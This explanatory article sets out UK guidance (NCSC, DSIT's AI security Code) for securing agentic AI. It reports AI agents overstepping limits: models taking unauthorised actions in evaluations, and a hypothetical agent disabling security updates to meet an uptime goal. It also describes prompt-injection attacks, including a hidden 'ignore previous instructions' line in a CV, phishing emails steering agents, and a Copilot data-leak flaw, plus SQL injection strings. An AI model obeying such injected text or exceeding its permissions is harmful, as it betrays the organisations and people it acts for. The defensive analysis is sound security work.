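# UK cyber security guidance for securing agentic AI systems

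## The UK bodies, their documents, and what an AI agent is

UK cyber security guidance for agentic AI is a set of advisory documents on how organisations should build and run AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as email or a payment system, without a person directing each step. Parliament has passed no law specifically on the security of these systems, and publication alone does not make the guidance binding. The guidance comes mainly from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which gives technical advice, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published a voluntary Code of Practice for AI security in January 2025. A European standard grew out of that Code. In 2026 the NCSC issued advice specifically on agents, once with agencies of four allied countries and once alone.

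### What an AI agent is

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. On its own, an LLM takes in text and returns text. A chatbot adds a conversation window, where a person asks something, reads the reply and decides what to do.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NCSC co-wrote, lists the parts of an agent as the model itself, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is any function, program or outside service that the agent can call. Memory holds what the agent carries from one step or session to the next. The planning workflow breaks a goal into steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last. The agencies also count permission to act on other systems among an agent's key attributes, so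 permissions are part of an agent from the start rather than an optional setting added later.

Suppose a small firm receives its invoices by email. With a chatbot, the bookkeeper pastes in an invoice and asks for the amount and the due date. The answer may be wrong, but she still makes the payment herself on the bank's website. If the firm instead connects the same model to the mailbox, the supplier ledger and the bank's payment service, and tells it to pay invoices on time, the model can act as an agent. An incoming email starts it (the agencies call such a condition a trigger). Without anyone typing anything, it reads the invoice, looks up the supplier in the ledger, checks its memory for earlier payments to the same account, concludes that the money is due and calls the payment service. If the invoice lacks an order number, the agent may search older mail for one or write to the supplier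 to ask, even though nobody listed those steps in advance.

The agencies describe this as accomplishing "underspecified objectives", meaning that the user states a goal and the system decides how to reach it. This freedom accounts for most of an agent's appeal and a good part of its risk. In one of their examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they force a restart. It would meet its target but leave the system open to attack. A chatbot that misunderstood the goal in the same way would only make a bad suggestion, which an administrator could ignore.

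The invoice agent also reads whatever strangers send it. The agencies warn that an attacker could put malicious instructions in a phishing email to make an agent that monitors a mailbox download malware. At the bookkeeper's firm, the attacker's obvious goal would be a payment. This attack is called prompt injection, in which a model treats text supplied by an attacker as an instruction. Chatbots are vulnerable to it too, but an agent also has the authority to carry out the instruction.

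The definition leaves some doubt about how much independence makes a system an agent. The agencies write that agentic systems should be able to run "without continuous human intervention". That would include an assistant that stops to ask the bookkeeper before any payment above £500, since nobody directs it between approvals. A few lines later, the same agencies contrast agents with generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content for people to use) and describe agents as acting "without requiring human intervention", which, read strictly, would exclude that assistant. The looser reading fits the NCSC's later usage better. The trade journalist Graham Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC counts as agents both systems that only make suggestions and systems that take decisions in live environments with little or no human involvement.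 On that view autonomy is a matter of degree, and the NCSC first advises organisations to work out how much of it a given task needs.

An agentic system may also contain several agents, some of which can create others to handle parts of a job. The invoice agent, for example, might start one agent to chase missing order numbers and another to reconcile the ledger. The agencies therefore speak of agentic AI *systems*, made up of one or more agents. When there are several, a fault in one can spread to others that trust its output.

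The agencies nevertheless stress that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", which run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. They want organisations to handle agents within their existing security arrangements rather than as a separate discipline. Much of the UK advice therefore applies familiar measures, such as access control, monitoring and incident response, to a new kind of user. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents and that the relevant standards are still immature.

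### The NCSC and DSIT

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (*NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Professional Security's account of the August advice). It publishes guidance for companies, public bodies and individuals but does not regulate them, and its influence rests on its technical standing. For example, it advises against giving an agent the login to a firm's main bank account, but it cannot fine a firm that does so.

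DSIT is a ministerial department, so it can bring forward legislation, but it chose to start with a voluntary Code for AI security. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, set out the plan in February 2025 in a written statement to Parliament, *The Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), and said the Code would form the basis of a global standard. In the same statement he separately promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". These would have applied to the makers of leading models, but not to a firm that merely connects such a model to its invoices.

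Most provisions in DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) use "shall", which can mislead readers into thinking the Code is legally binding. DSIT defines the word as marking "a requirement for the voluntary Code", so an organisation that disregards a "shall" fails to meet the Code but does not break the law by that alone. Other laws still apply. DSIT notes that anyone whose AI system uses personal data may have data protection obligations, and refers them to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. If the invoice agent sent customers' details to a stranger, those obligations would apply even if the firm had never read the Code. Two companies can also make a voluntary text binding between them by writing it into a contract.

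DSIT developed the Code in close collaboration with the NCSC, according to DSIT's (2025) accompanying press notice, and NCSC officials reviewed each draft of the guide to it. DSIT wrote numbered provisions and assigned them to types of organisation, while the NCSC mostly writes explanation and practical advice for the people who design and defend systems.

### The documents in order

The series starts in November 2023, when the NCSC published its *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which 19 international partners endorsed. The guidelines cover AI systems in general, and DSIT names them as a foundation of its Code.

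From 15 May to 9 August 2024, DSIT held a public consultation, known as a call for views, on a draft of the Code and the plan to turn it into a standard. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, most of them from organisations, including industry associations replying for their members. About 80% supported the two-part plan of a Code followed by a standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The draft had 12 principles and the published Code has 13, so those figures do not map exactly onto the final text. Because respondents chose to reply, the figures are fair evidence that interested firms accepted the idea of a voluntary baseline, but weak evidence of how many firms would meet it.

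DSIT published the Code on 31 January 2025. The Code's 13 principles run from the design of an AI system to the disposal of its data. The department said a separate code was needed because AI differs from other software, citing risks such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and indirect prompt injection (placing hostile instructions in content the model reads). It wanted the Code to be read as an addendum to its code of practice for software in general.

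DSIT published an implementation guide with the Code because respondents to the consultation had asked for more help in applying it. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, wrote the guide, according to DSIT's web page for both documents, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). He also co-leads the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common security risks maintained by the software security non-profit OWASP.

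DSIT's Code covers agents as one kind of AI system, though neither its scope nor its definitions of the responsible parties single agents out. The scope is "AI systems", which includes generative AI. Some provisions suit agents well. For example, where an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, its Developers and System Operators (the Code's names for those who create or adapt a system and those who deploy it) must grant it only the permissions it needs to function, and must assess the risk of each. In the bookkeeper's firm, this would apply directly to what the agent may do at the bank.

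In January 2025 DSIT announced that it would submit the Code and the guide to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an international standards body, to become a technical specification, TS 104 223, and an accompanying report, TR 104 128. A full European standard, EN 304 223, followed. Although the standard derives from a text about AI in general, by May 2026 the NCSC was directing readers to it for baseline requirements on AI systems "writ large, including agentic systems", in a summary that the business site New Business reprinted.

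On 8 December 2025 the NCSC published a post on prompt injection, a weakness of LLMs. The post is relevant to agents because they inherit the weaknesses of the model inside them.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which NCSC New Zealand dates to 1 May 2026, is joint guidance devoted entirely to AI agents. Six agencies from five countries wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency of the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the NCSCs of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise government, critical infrastructure and industry organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give it broad or unrestricted access, and to consider first whether they could simplify or drop the process they want to automate.

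The NCSC's own summary of the joint guidance, also from May, advises organisations to begin with tightly bounded pilots, to settle who owns an agent and who can stop it before connecting it to real data, and not to deploy an agent whose actions nobody can understand, monitor or contain. The NCSC still supports adopting agents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes its closing encouragement of "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption".

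That summer, several AI models took unauthorised actions during evaluations on the open internet. The NCSC responded on 4 August with a statement calling for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight, the UK Defence Journal reported. It then published a blog post with practical advice on managing the cyber risk of agentic AI. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the post to 20 August. The post was for people who design or operate these systems in the public sector and in businesses of every size, according to *Cyber roundup*, a bulletin from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body.

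The NCSC's starting point shifted between May and August. The joint guidance in May recommended using agents only for low-risk work. The August post is mainly for organisations whose agents will have what Turner describes as significant levels of autonomy, and it covers how to contain them. The two are compatible, since the NCSC still tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy and risk they will accept. But an organisation that followed the May recommendation would have much less need of the August post.

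### The formal guidance still to come

The NCSC presented the August post as interim advice. It is working with partners on formal guidance that will replace it, and it expects good practice to change as the technology matures and evidence accumulates. Searches on 4 December 2026 found no such guidance, so the August post was then the NCSC's latest known text on running autonomous agents securely. In mid-November, Biometric Update's news report *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* still measured a security product for controlling agents against the August post and the joint guidance of May.

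Two other NCSC publications from the autumn are easily mistaken for the promised guidance, but neither covers the bookkeeper's firm, which needs to keep its own agent within bounds. In September the NCSC advised security teams on using agents for their own defence, starting with the lowest-risk tasks, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. On 24 November it published an eight-point plan for organisations under attack from other people's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the plan was prompted by the spread among criminals of automated frameworks that began as legitimate security-testing tools.

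## The Code of Practice: baseline requirements and who they fall on

DSIT describes the principles in its Code as "baseline" principles. These are the minimum measures that any organisation creating or running an AI system ought to have in place, whatever the system does. The title of *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a note on the Code by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reflects this meaning. Each organisation decides how far to go beyond the minimum. Under provision 3.1.3, System Operators choose their controls partly by cost and by how much risk they are willing to tolerate. A firm could therefore meet every provision and still run an agent that a competent attacker can turn against the firm.

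### How "shall", "should" and "may" work

DSIT took the Code's terms "shall", "should" and "may" from the bodies that write technical standards. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" something an organisation is free to do. An organisation that skips a recommendation can still claim to follow the Code, although it ought to have a reason. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos is a little stricter and expects organisations to follow the recommendations too, unless the type of model they use makes one inapplicable.

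Several requirements leave room for judgement or apply only under certain conditions. For example, a System Operator may use a poorly documented component only if it can justify the choice in writing (7.2).

Anyone can claim to follow the Code without proving it. Sotiropoulos left out any method for verifying conformity, reasoning that standards bodies have their own process for that and that the assurance and certification sector has a role. For each provision, his guide names the underlying risk and gives example measures for four fictional organisations, though an organisation can meet the provision by other means. He scales the measures down for small teams, which may, for instance, record their risk assessments on a wiki page rather than adopt a formal governance framework.

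### The 13 principles

DSIT sorts the principles into five phases of an AI system's life and names the parties that each principle mainly concerns. One of these parties, the Data Custodian, is roughly whoever controls the data that a system uses.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians |
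| | 2. Design for security as well as function | Developers, System Operators |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, System Operators |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, System Operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, System Operators |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians |
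| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, System Operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | No party listed; mostly System Operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, System Operators |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, System Operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, System Operators |

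The phases are a convenient but imprecise way to divide the AI lifecycle. DSIT admits that international frameworks disagree on what the lifecycle contains, and Sotiropoulos points out that testing, which is listed under development, matters just as much at deployment. Agents blur the boundaries further. For example, when the bookkeeper's firm gives its invoice agent access to a second mailbox, it is redesigning a system that is already in use. Provision 3.1.1 covers that case reasonably well because it requires organisations to repeat threat modelling whenever they add or change a setting, at any stage.

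### The provisions that bear on agents

Under provision 2.2, Developers and System Operators must design and build AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. An invoice agent could encounter all three in a week: a forged invoice containing instructions, a credit note that looks like a bill, and a model that goes offline halfway through a payment run. DSIT gives no test for "withstand". Sotiropoulos suggests threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack the system and how, then choosing controls to match and writing a test for each one. He assumes that some attacks will succeed anyway, so the design must also deal with a partly compromised system.

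Provision 2.4 requires anyone who uses an external component to assess its AI-specific security risks and carry out due diligence (checks on the component and its supplier) as part of their normal software process. For an agent, this applies to the model and any connector or code library around it. Sotiropoulos recommends recording where each component came from, scanning it for known vulnerabilities and using only approved sources. He also warns that large models can do many things the buyer never asked for, and that the buyer has to make sure someone manages the risks it cares about.

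Provision 3.1.2 deals with those unrequested abilities by requiring developers to manage the risk where a model has functions that the system does not need. DSIT's example is a multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text, in a system that uses only one of them. If the invoice agent needs only typed text, its ability to read pictures gives an attacker another place to put instructions. Sotiropoulos would block the unused functions, or at least include them in the threat model. The provision covers surplus functions in the model. A connector that can delete mail when the agent only has to read it comes under provision 2.6 instead, which limits an AI system's permissions to what it needs.

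Provision 3.2 requires Developers to tell System Operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and System Operators must pass that on to End-users, the people who use the system. The warning should describe the risk, its possible effects and what the recipient can do about it. In Sotiropoulos's example, a Developer warns that an application for summarising documents may be open to indirect prompt injection, so that the operator can add checks on incoming PDF files. The bookkeeper's firm would need much the same warning about invoices. If it is passed on, the bookkeeper learns that an email can steer the agent before a wrong payment is made.

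In provision 3.4, DSIT recommends that organisations keep monitoring and reviewing their infrastructure, and acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after an organisation has applied its controls. It does not state what the risk is higher than, though ordinary software is the natural comparison. For a firm deciding whether to let an agent make payments, this matters more than many of the requirements, because the firm must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable after meeting them all.

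Provision 4.1 of the Code recommends that Developers or System Operators build in the capability for human oversight. Provision 4.3 is a requirement, but it applies only "where human oversight is a risk control". If a firm records a bookkeeper's approval of payments above £500 as a safeguard, somebody must build the approval step, verify that it works and maintain it. A firm that never names oversight as a safeguard has only the recommendation to consider on this point. The weaker plan therefore carries fewer specific requirements, although the general duty in 3.1 to manage security risks applies to both firms.

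Sotiropoulos uses a hypothetical chatbot to show how provision 4.1 could apply to a system that takes actions. When the chatbot gains the ability to book appointments and order office supplies, staff get an override that lets them cancel its actions afterwards, because a mistake would do limited harm. When it starts offering personalised packages to customers, which carries higher legal and reputational risks, an operator has to approve each package first.

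Under provision 8.3, Developers should keep a log of changes to the system prompt and to other configuration that affects how the system works, and may share the log with operators and users. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. In many agents it contains rules such as "ask before paying a new supplier", so editing one line can remove a safeguard without any change to the program's code. Sotiropoulos would record the date, author and nature of each change, and alert administrators when someone alters a prompt that acts as a guardrail. The log is a recommendation, but provision 2.3 requires Developers to keep an audit trail that covers the management of prompts. A Developer following the Code must therefore keep some record, but can decide how detailed it is.

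### What the 2023 guidelines had already covered

Much of this comes from the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which cover secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. DSIT kept that order and added a fifth phase for the end of a system's life, which the *Guidelines* mention only briefly, in a passage on technical debt. Unlike the Code, the *Guidelines* describe what a well-run provider does, in sentences that begin "you", and do not separate requirements from recommendations.

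The older text is more direct about restricting the actions of AI components, a point that is central to agents. It covers components that need to trigger actions, such as amending files or sending output to external systems. This describes an agent fairly well, although the passage does not use the word. The NCSC expects the provider to apply "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions", with fail-safes outside the model if necessary, some of which can be ordinary software with no AI.

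DSIT addressed the same problem through permissions in provision 2.6 and did not carry over the NCSC's wording on fail-safes. The two approaches partly overlap. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to pay, so granting that permission satisfies 2.6 if someone has assessed the risk. The NCSC's wording more clearly covers a rule in the payment software that refuses any transfer to a bank account added that day, whatever the agent has concluded.

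The NCSC also looked at application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program calls another. A provider that sends data to an outside API should control what goes out, for example by making users log in and confirm before they send sensitive information. A provider that offers an API should protect the AI system from attacks through it. DSIT made protecting offered APIs a requirement in provision 6.2 and gave limits on the rate of requests as an example. The Code has no specific provision on controlling data sent to outside APIs. The nearest are a general duty to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.4) and a duty to tell End-users where their data goes (10.1).

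That omission matters for agents, which may send text from a mailbox to an outside model at every step. The NCSC's own example is also hard to apply to the invoice agent, because it relies on a user being there to confirm, and the invoice agent is meant to run with nobody present.

The other large difference is in how responsibility is assigned. The NCSC used two roles, a provider who builds and runs the system and a user who supplies inputs and receives outputs, while acknowledging that real supply chains are more complicated. It argued that users, including firms that build someone else's AI component into their own product, usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. Component providers should therefore take responsibility for security further down the chain, and where they cannot remove a risk, they should explain it and advise on safe use. Provision 3.2 of the Code keeps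 the duty to warn, but DSIT replaced the provider and the user with five roles.

### Five roles, and one firm that holds several

A **Developer** is any business, organisation or individual that creates or adapts an AI model or system. A **System Operator** is any business or organisation responsible for embedding or deploying one in its own infrastructure, and the term includes contractors who do this for clients. A **Data Custodian** controls the permissions or integrity of the data a system needs, or sets the policy for using it. **End-users** are employees and UK consumers who use the system.

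DSIT awkwardly defines the fifth role, the **Affected Entity**, as individuals and technologies that "are not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. It presumably means those affected indirectly, since the definition would otherwise cover almost everyone. These entities need not interact with the system.

One organisation can hold several roles at once. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm rents a model from a vendor and buys a connector through a reseller. The connector is a small program, made by a third company, that lets the model search, read and send mail in the firm's mailboxes. On the most natural reading, the roles are as follows.

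| Party | Role under the Code | Main duties or position |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Developer | Test the model (9.1), protect its API (6.2), warn operators of unresolved threats (3.2) |
| Connector's maker | Uncertain | A Developer's duties, if the connector counts as part of an AI system it created or adapted |
| Reseller | Probably outside the Code | None under the Code |
| The firm | System Operator, Data Custodian and probably Developer | Assess components (2.4), limit permissions (2.6), withstand attacks (2.2), warn staff (3.2) |
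| The bookkeeper | End-user | Protect sensitive data (5.4) |
| Suppliers who email invoices | Affected Entities | No duties; should receive support after an incident (10.3) |

Whether the firm is also a Developer determines who must look after the agent's instructions. DSIT's table of examples classes an organisation that "only uses third-party AI components" as a System Operator, and one that creates an AI system for in-house use as a Developer. The bookkeeper's firm trained no models, but it chose and combined the components and wrote the system prompt. If it were only a System Operator, the recommendation in 8.3 to log prompt changes and the requirement in 3.1.2 to manage surplus functions would not apply to it. The model vendor could not do either job, because it never sees the prompt as part of a payment process.

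The better reading is that combining a model, tools and instructions counts as adapting an AI system. Sotiropoulos's first scenario supports this reading. In it, an organisation builds a chatbot on a model it accesses through an outside provider's API, and he expects that organisation to log its own prompt changes.

Provision 2.5 requires Data Custodians, such as the firm, to check that the intended use of a system suits the sensitivity of the data "it was trained on". The sensitive data here is in the mailbox, which the agent reads while it works but was not trained on. Sotiropoulos again reads the provision broadly and has custodians review a chatbot's uses, access and policies, but a firm that had only the Code could reasonably conclude that 2.5 did not apply to it.

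### The vendor exclusion

DSIT considers that organisations which "offer or sell models and components" without a role in developing or deploying them are not likely to be in scope, and points them to its codes on software and on cyber governance instead. The exclusion applies to resellers, but a vendor that made the model it sells is still a Developer.

Warnings can then fail to reach System Operators. Suppose the connector's maker discovers that its program passes hidden text in emails straight to the model, and that it cannot prevent this. If the maker counts as a Developer, it must tell System Operators, but it may not know who they are, because the reseller has the customer list. The Code has no provision for the reseller to forward the warning. A security update could fail to reach operators for the same reason, since provision 11.1 also relies on Developers notifying them.

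The maker's position is less clear than the reseller's. The exclusion does not cover the maker, because it developed the connector. But a Developer has to create or adapt an AI model or system, and a program that moves mail between two other programs may be neither. If the connector ships with its own prompts, or decides which emails the model sees, the case for calling its maker a Developer is fairly strong. If it only relays requests, the maker looks like an ordinary software vendor, whose duties under the separate software code do not cover the model. DSIT's examples, all hedged with "likely", do not resolve this.

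The firm is left to rely on its own diligence. It must assess the connector under 2.4, and under 2.7 it must carry out due diligence on any external provider and *should* make sure that the provider follows the Code. In Sotiropoulos's version, the firm asks the provider for evidence and, if there is none, reviews the provider's published documentation. That is a sensible fallback for a small business, but it leaves the judgement with the party that the NCSC in 2023 thought least able to make it.

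### Agents and prompt injection in the text

The introduction, 13 principles and glossary of the Code do not use the words "agent" or "agentic", but two definitions come close. DSIT defines AI as systems that can operate "with varying levels of autonomy", which includes agents. It also lists "autonomous systems" among the technologies that may be Affected Entities, so a supplier's automated ordering system that receives a wrong message from the invoice agent would count. In that definition the autonomous system is affected by AI, and no provision deals with it as the system to be secured.

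DSIT also says little about prompt injection, mentioning the indirect form only in the introduction. Provision 3.1 gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of AI-specific attacks. The last two extract information about a model's training data. The glossary defines data poisoning, model inversion and "prompt", but not prompt injection. A firm that based its threat model on the examples in Provision 3.1 would prepare for attacks on training data it does not have and overlook an email that makes its agent redirect a payment.

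Provision 2.2 applies to a stranger's email containing a forged invoice, because it covers adversarial attacks, which the glossary explains as malicious inputs that exploit a system's machine learning. Under the related provision 9.4.1, Developers should check that a model's outputs do not give System Operators or End-users unintended influence over the system, but this does not cover the sender of the invoice, who is neither.

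Sotiropoulos supplies most of what is missing. He defines agentic systems as AI systems that can start and carry out actions autonomously, often by interacting with other systems, and "excessive agency" as the ability to act beyond a system's intended scope. Under provision 2.6, he calls for extreme care with the accounts agentic systems use, because their actions are not fully predictable and an attacker may manipulate them. His examples cover prompt injection in staff training, threat models, and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) that use malicious PDF uploads. In one example, an organisation switches off a chatbot's email function after an attacker abuses it through prompt injection, then explains the change to its staff.

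He also has organisations rate the threat for each use. Indirect prompt injection scores high for a chatbot that helps with recruitment and low for one that summarises internal documents. These ratings are reasonable for the chatbots he describes, but the low one would need reviewing if the summariser became able to read or send external email.

His four scenarios are a chatbot, a fraud-detection model, a company that sells access to its own LLM, and a small organisation that develops an openly available one. None is an agent from the start, though the chatbot comes closest because it gains autonomous actions in later examples. His definition of prompt injection likewise covers prompts that produce harmful outputs, which suits a system that produces text. Readers running an invoice agent have to work out for themselves how a harmful output could lead to a harmful payment.

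### General wording and its limits

The objection that a general baseline misses agents has some force. Much of the Code protects training data and models, which a firm renting a model has little to do with. The Code recommends but does not require that a human be able to intervene, perhaps the first thing one would want in a system that spends money. No provision covers an agent's memory, or one agent starting another.

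General wording does have the advantage of not going out of date when products change. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, earlier advice that underlies the 2023 guidelines, use a generic workflow for this reason, so that they cover systems regardless of their data, algorithm or setting. Provision 2.6 applies to the invoice agent as written, whereas a provision drafted around the agents of 2024 might already seem dated.

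The NCSC says in the same document that its principles do not specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because of fundamental differences in how such applications work. General wording therefore works only as long as new systems resemble the ones it was written for. Agents resemble them in part. Their accounts, networks and suppliers are ordinary IT, which the Code's general terms cover well. But the systems in DSIT's examples have no close equivalent to the step where a model reads a stranger's text and then acts on it, and the Code's provisions for that step are thin or optional.

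A general code can cope with this if someone keeps the detailed guidance beneath it current. DSIT promised to update both the Code and the guide to match the eventual ETSI texts, but in May 2026 its web page listed no change since publication. The NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, also committed to reviewing the 2023 guidelines regularly, though the detail on agents arrived in separate publications in 2026. A large company with a security team can read those alongside the Code and work out how they fit together. If the bookkeeper's firm reads only the Code, it will find a requirement to withstand attacks but no mention, after the introduction, of the attack most likely to reach its agent.

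## Prompt injection and why the NCSC treats it as a permanent risk

The Code barely mentions prompt injection, but the NCSC addressed it in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, warned security professionals not to assume that they could fix prompt injection the way web developers learned to fix SQL injection, an older flaw that looks similar. His practical advice, which he aligned with the ETSI specification TS 104 223, is to plan for some attacks to succeed and to reconsider using an LLM wherever an organisation could not tolerate a successful attack.

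### Direct and indirect injection

An application built on an LLM often sends the model the developer's instructions and the material to work on as a single block of text. According to David C, the problem arises when the developer treats the model's reply as though a firm boundary had separated the instructions from the material. Anyone who can write part of the material can also try to write instructions.

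In direct prompt injection, the attacker types hostile text into the application. Silicon UK reports an example from an earlier NCSC warning, in which a security researcher attacked MathGPT, a model that turned plain-language questions into code for doing mathematics. The researcher obtained a sensitive API key (a credential that identifies one program to another) and then disclosed the attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a version for agents, in which a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

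An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the application. In David C's example, recruitment software prompts an LLM to score whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden an instruction in the file to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter looking at the page would not see this text, but the model receives it with the rest of its input and may act on it.

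*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one name for both direct and indirect prompt injection. The distinction still matters for the bookkeeper's firm because different people could carry out each kind of attack on the invoice agent. Only her colleagues can type instructions to the agent, but anyone who knows the firm's address can send it an email.

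### The comparison with SQL injection

David C's argument has four steps:

1. Databases can keep instructions apart from data, which gives developers a reliable fix for SQL injection.
2. An LLM only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.
3. The model therefore has no boundary between instructions and data for a developer to enforce.
4. Developers can make prompt injection rarer and less harmful, but they will probably never eliminate it as they can eliminate SQL injection.

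SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. Suppose a web page asks for a customer's name and looks up the account balance. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor typed into the command. For a visitor who types "tom", the database receives this:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` changes the command itself:

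```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, so the database returns every customer's balance.

The fix is a parameterised query. As OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains, it forces the developer to write the whole command first, with a placeholder where the visitor's text will go:

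```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The program passes the visitor's text separately, as a value for the placeholder. By then nothing in that text can alter the command. The database searches for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1`, and presumably finds none. This protection doesn't depend on detecting suspicious text, so cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker.

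David C argues that LLMs have nothing comparable. A developer can write "instructions" above one passage and "CV" above another, but those labels are just more text in the same prompt. They make some continuations more likely and others less likely but, unlike the placeholder, do not rule any out.

His certainty varies. In some places he thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, or sees "a good chance" of it. Elsewhere, he tells risk owners without qualification that the risk will remain and that no product can fully remove it. The unqualified claim is sensible for planning, since a firm cannot rely on a fix that may never arrive. But his reasoning supports only the weaker claim, because it concerns current LLMs and leaves open whether someone will build a model that works differently.

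### The confused deputy

David C would rather treat the LLM as a "confused deputy" than compare prompt injection to code injection. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. According to the summary in Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, the compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write to any file there. One customer named the system's billing file, which was in that directory, as the output file, and the compiler's own permission allowed the write.

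A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with less privilege gets to act on their behalf. The agencies apply the term to agents in a scenario where an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, these actions look like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection.

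Programmers can fix Hardy's compiler by making it use the customer's own permissions whenever it opens a file that the customer has named. The trick then fails every time, because the program can always identify which file name came from the customer. An LLM, which David C calls "inherently confusable", receives the request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and whether it acts for the stranger depends on how it happens to continue that text.

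David C concludes from this that designers should treat the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The bookkeeper's firm should therefore assess its invoice agent as though every stranger who emails it could log in to the payment service. He also passes on a suggestion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

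A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's own content, shows that prompt injection affects large commercial products. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an email from an outsider could lead Copilot to disclose internal information, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The recipient did not have to do anything, and the attacker needed no account. Microsoft scored the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the American National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft repaired the service and reported no known exploitation against customers. Fixing this flaw does not necessarily mean that the model inside Copilot now keeps instructions apart from data.

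### Whether the SQL problem went away

David C writes that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites", after attacks peaked around 2010 and a decade of data leaks pushed developers towards safer defaults. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a ranking by the American non-profit that catalogues software flaws, fits poorly with this, as it places SQL injection second, up from third the year before. However, a companion analysis by MITRE (2025) leaves SQL injection out of the ten leading weaknesses among vulnerabilities with known exploitation. MITRE suggests several possible reasons for such gaps, including that code-scanning tools find some flaws easily. Developers apparently still write the flaw often, even if attackers now exploit other weaknesses more.

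The argument still holds, because it depends only on there being a remedy that works when applied, as parameterised queries do. The ranking is relevant to how long the risk from LLMs might last, though. SQL injection is still near the top of the list nearly 30 years after it was first described, despite a well-known remedy in practically every programming language. If somebody found an equivalent remedy for LLMs tomorrow, the applications that firms are building now could stay vulnerable for years.

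Even the SQL remedy has limits, because a placeholder cannot stand for a table name or a sort order. When a developer must take such a value from a user, OWASP recommends matching it against a short list of permitted values in the code. Some agent designs also rely on such lists.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

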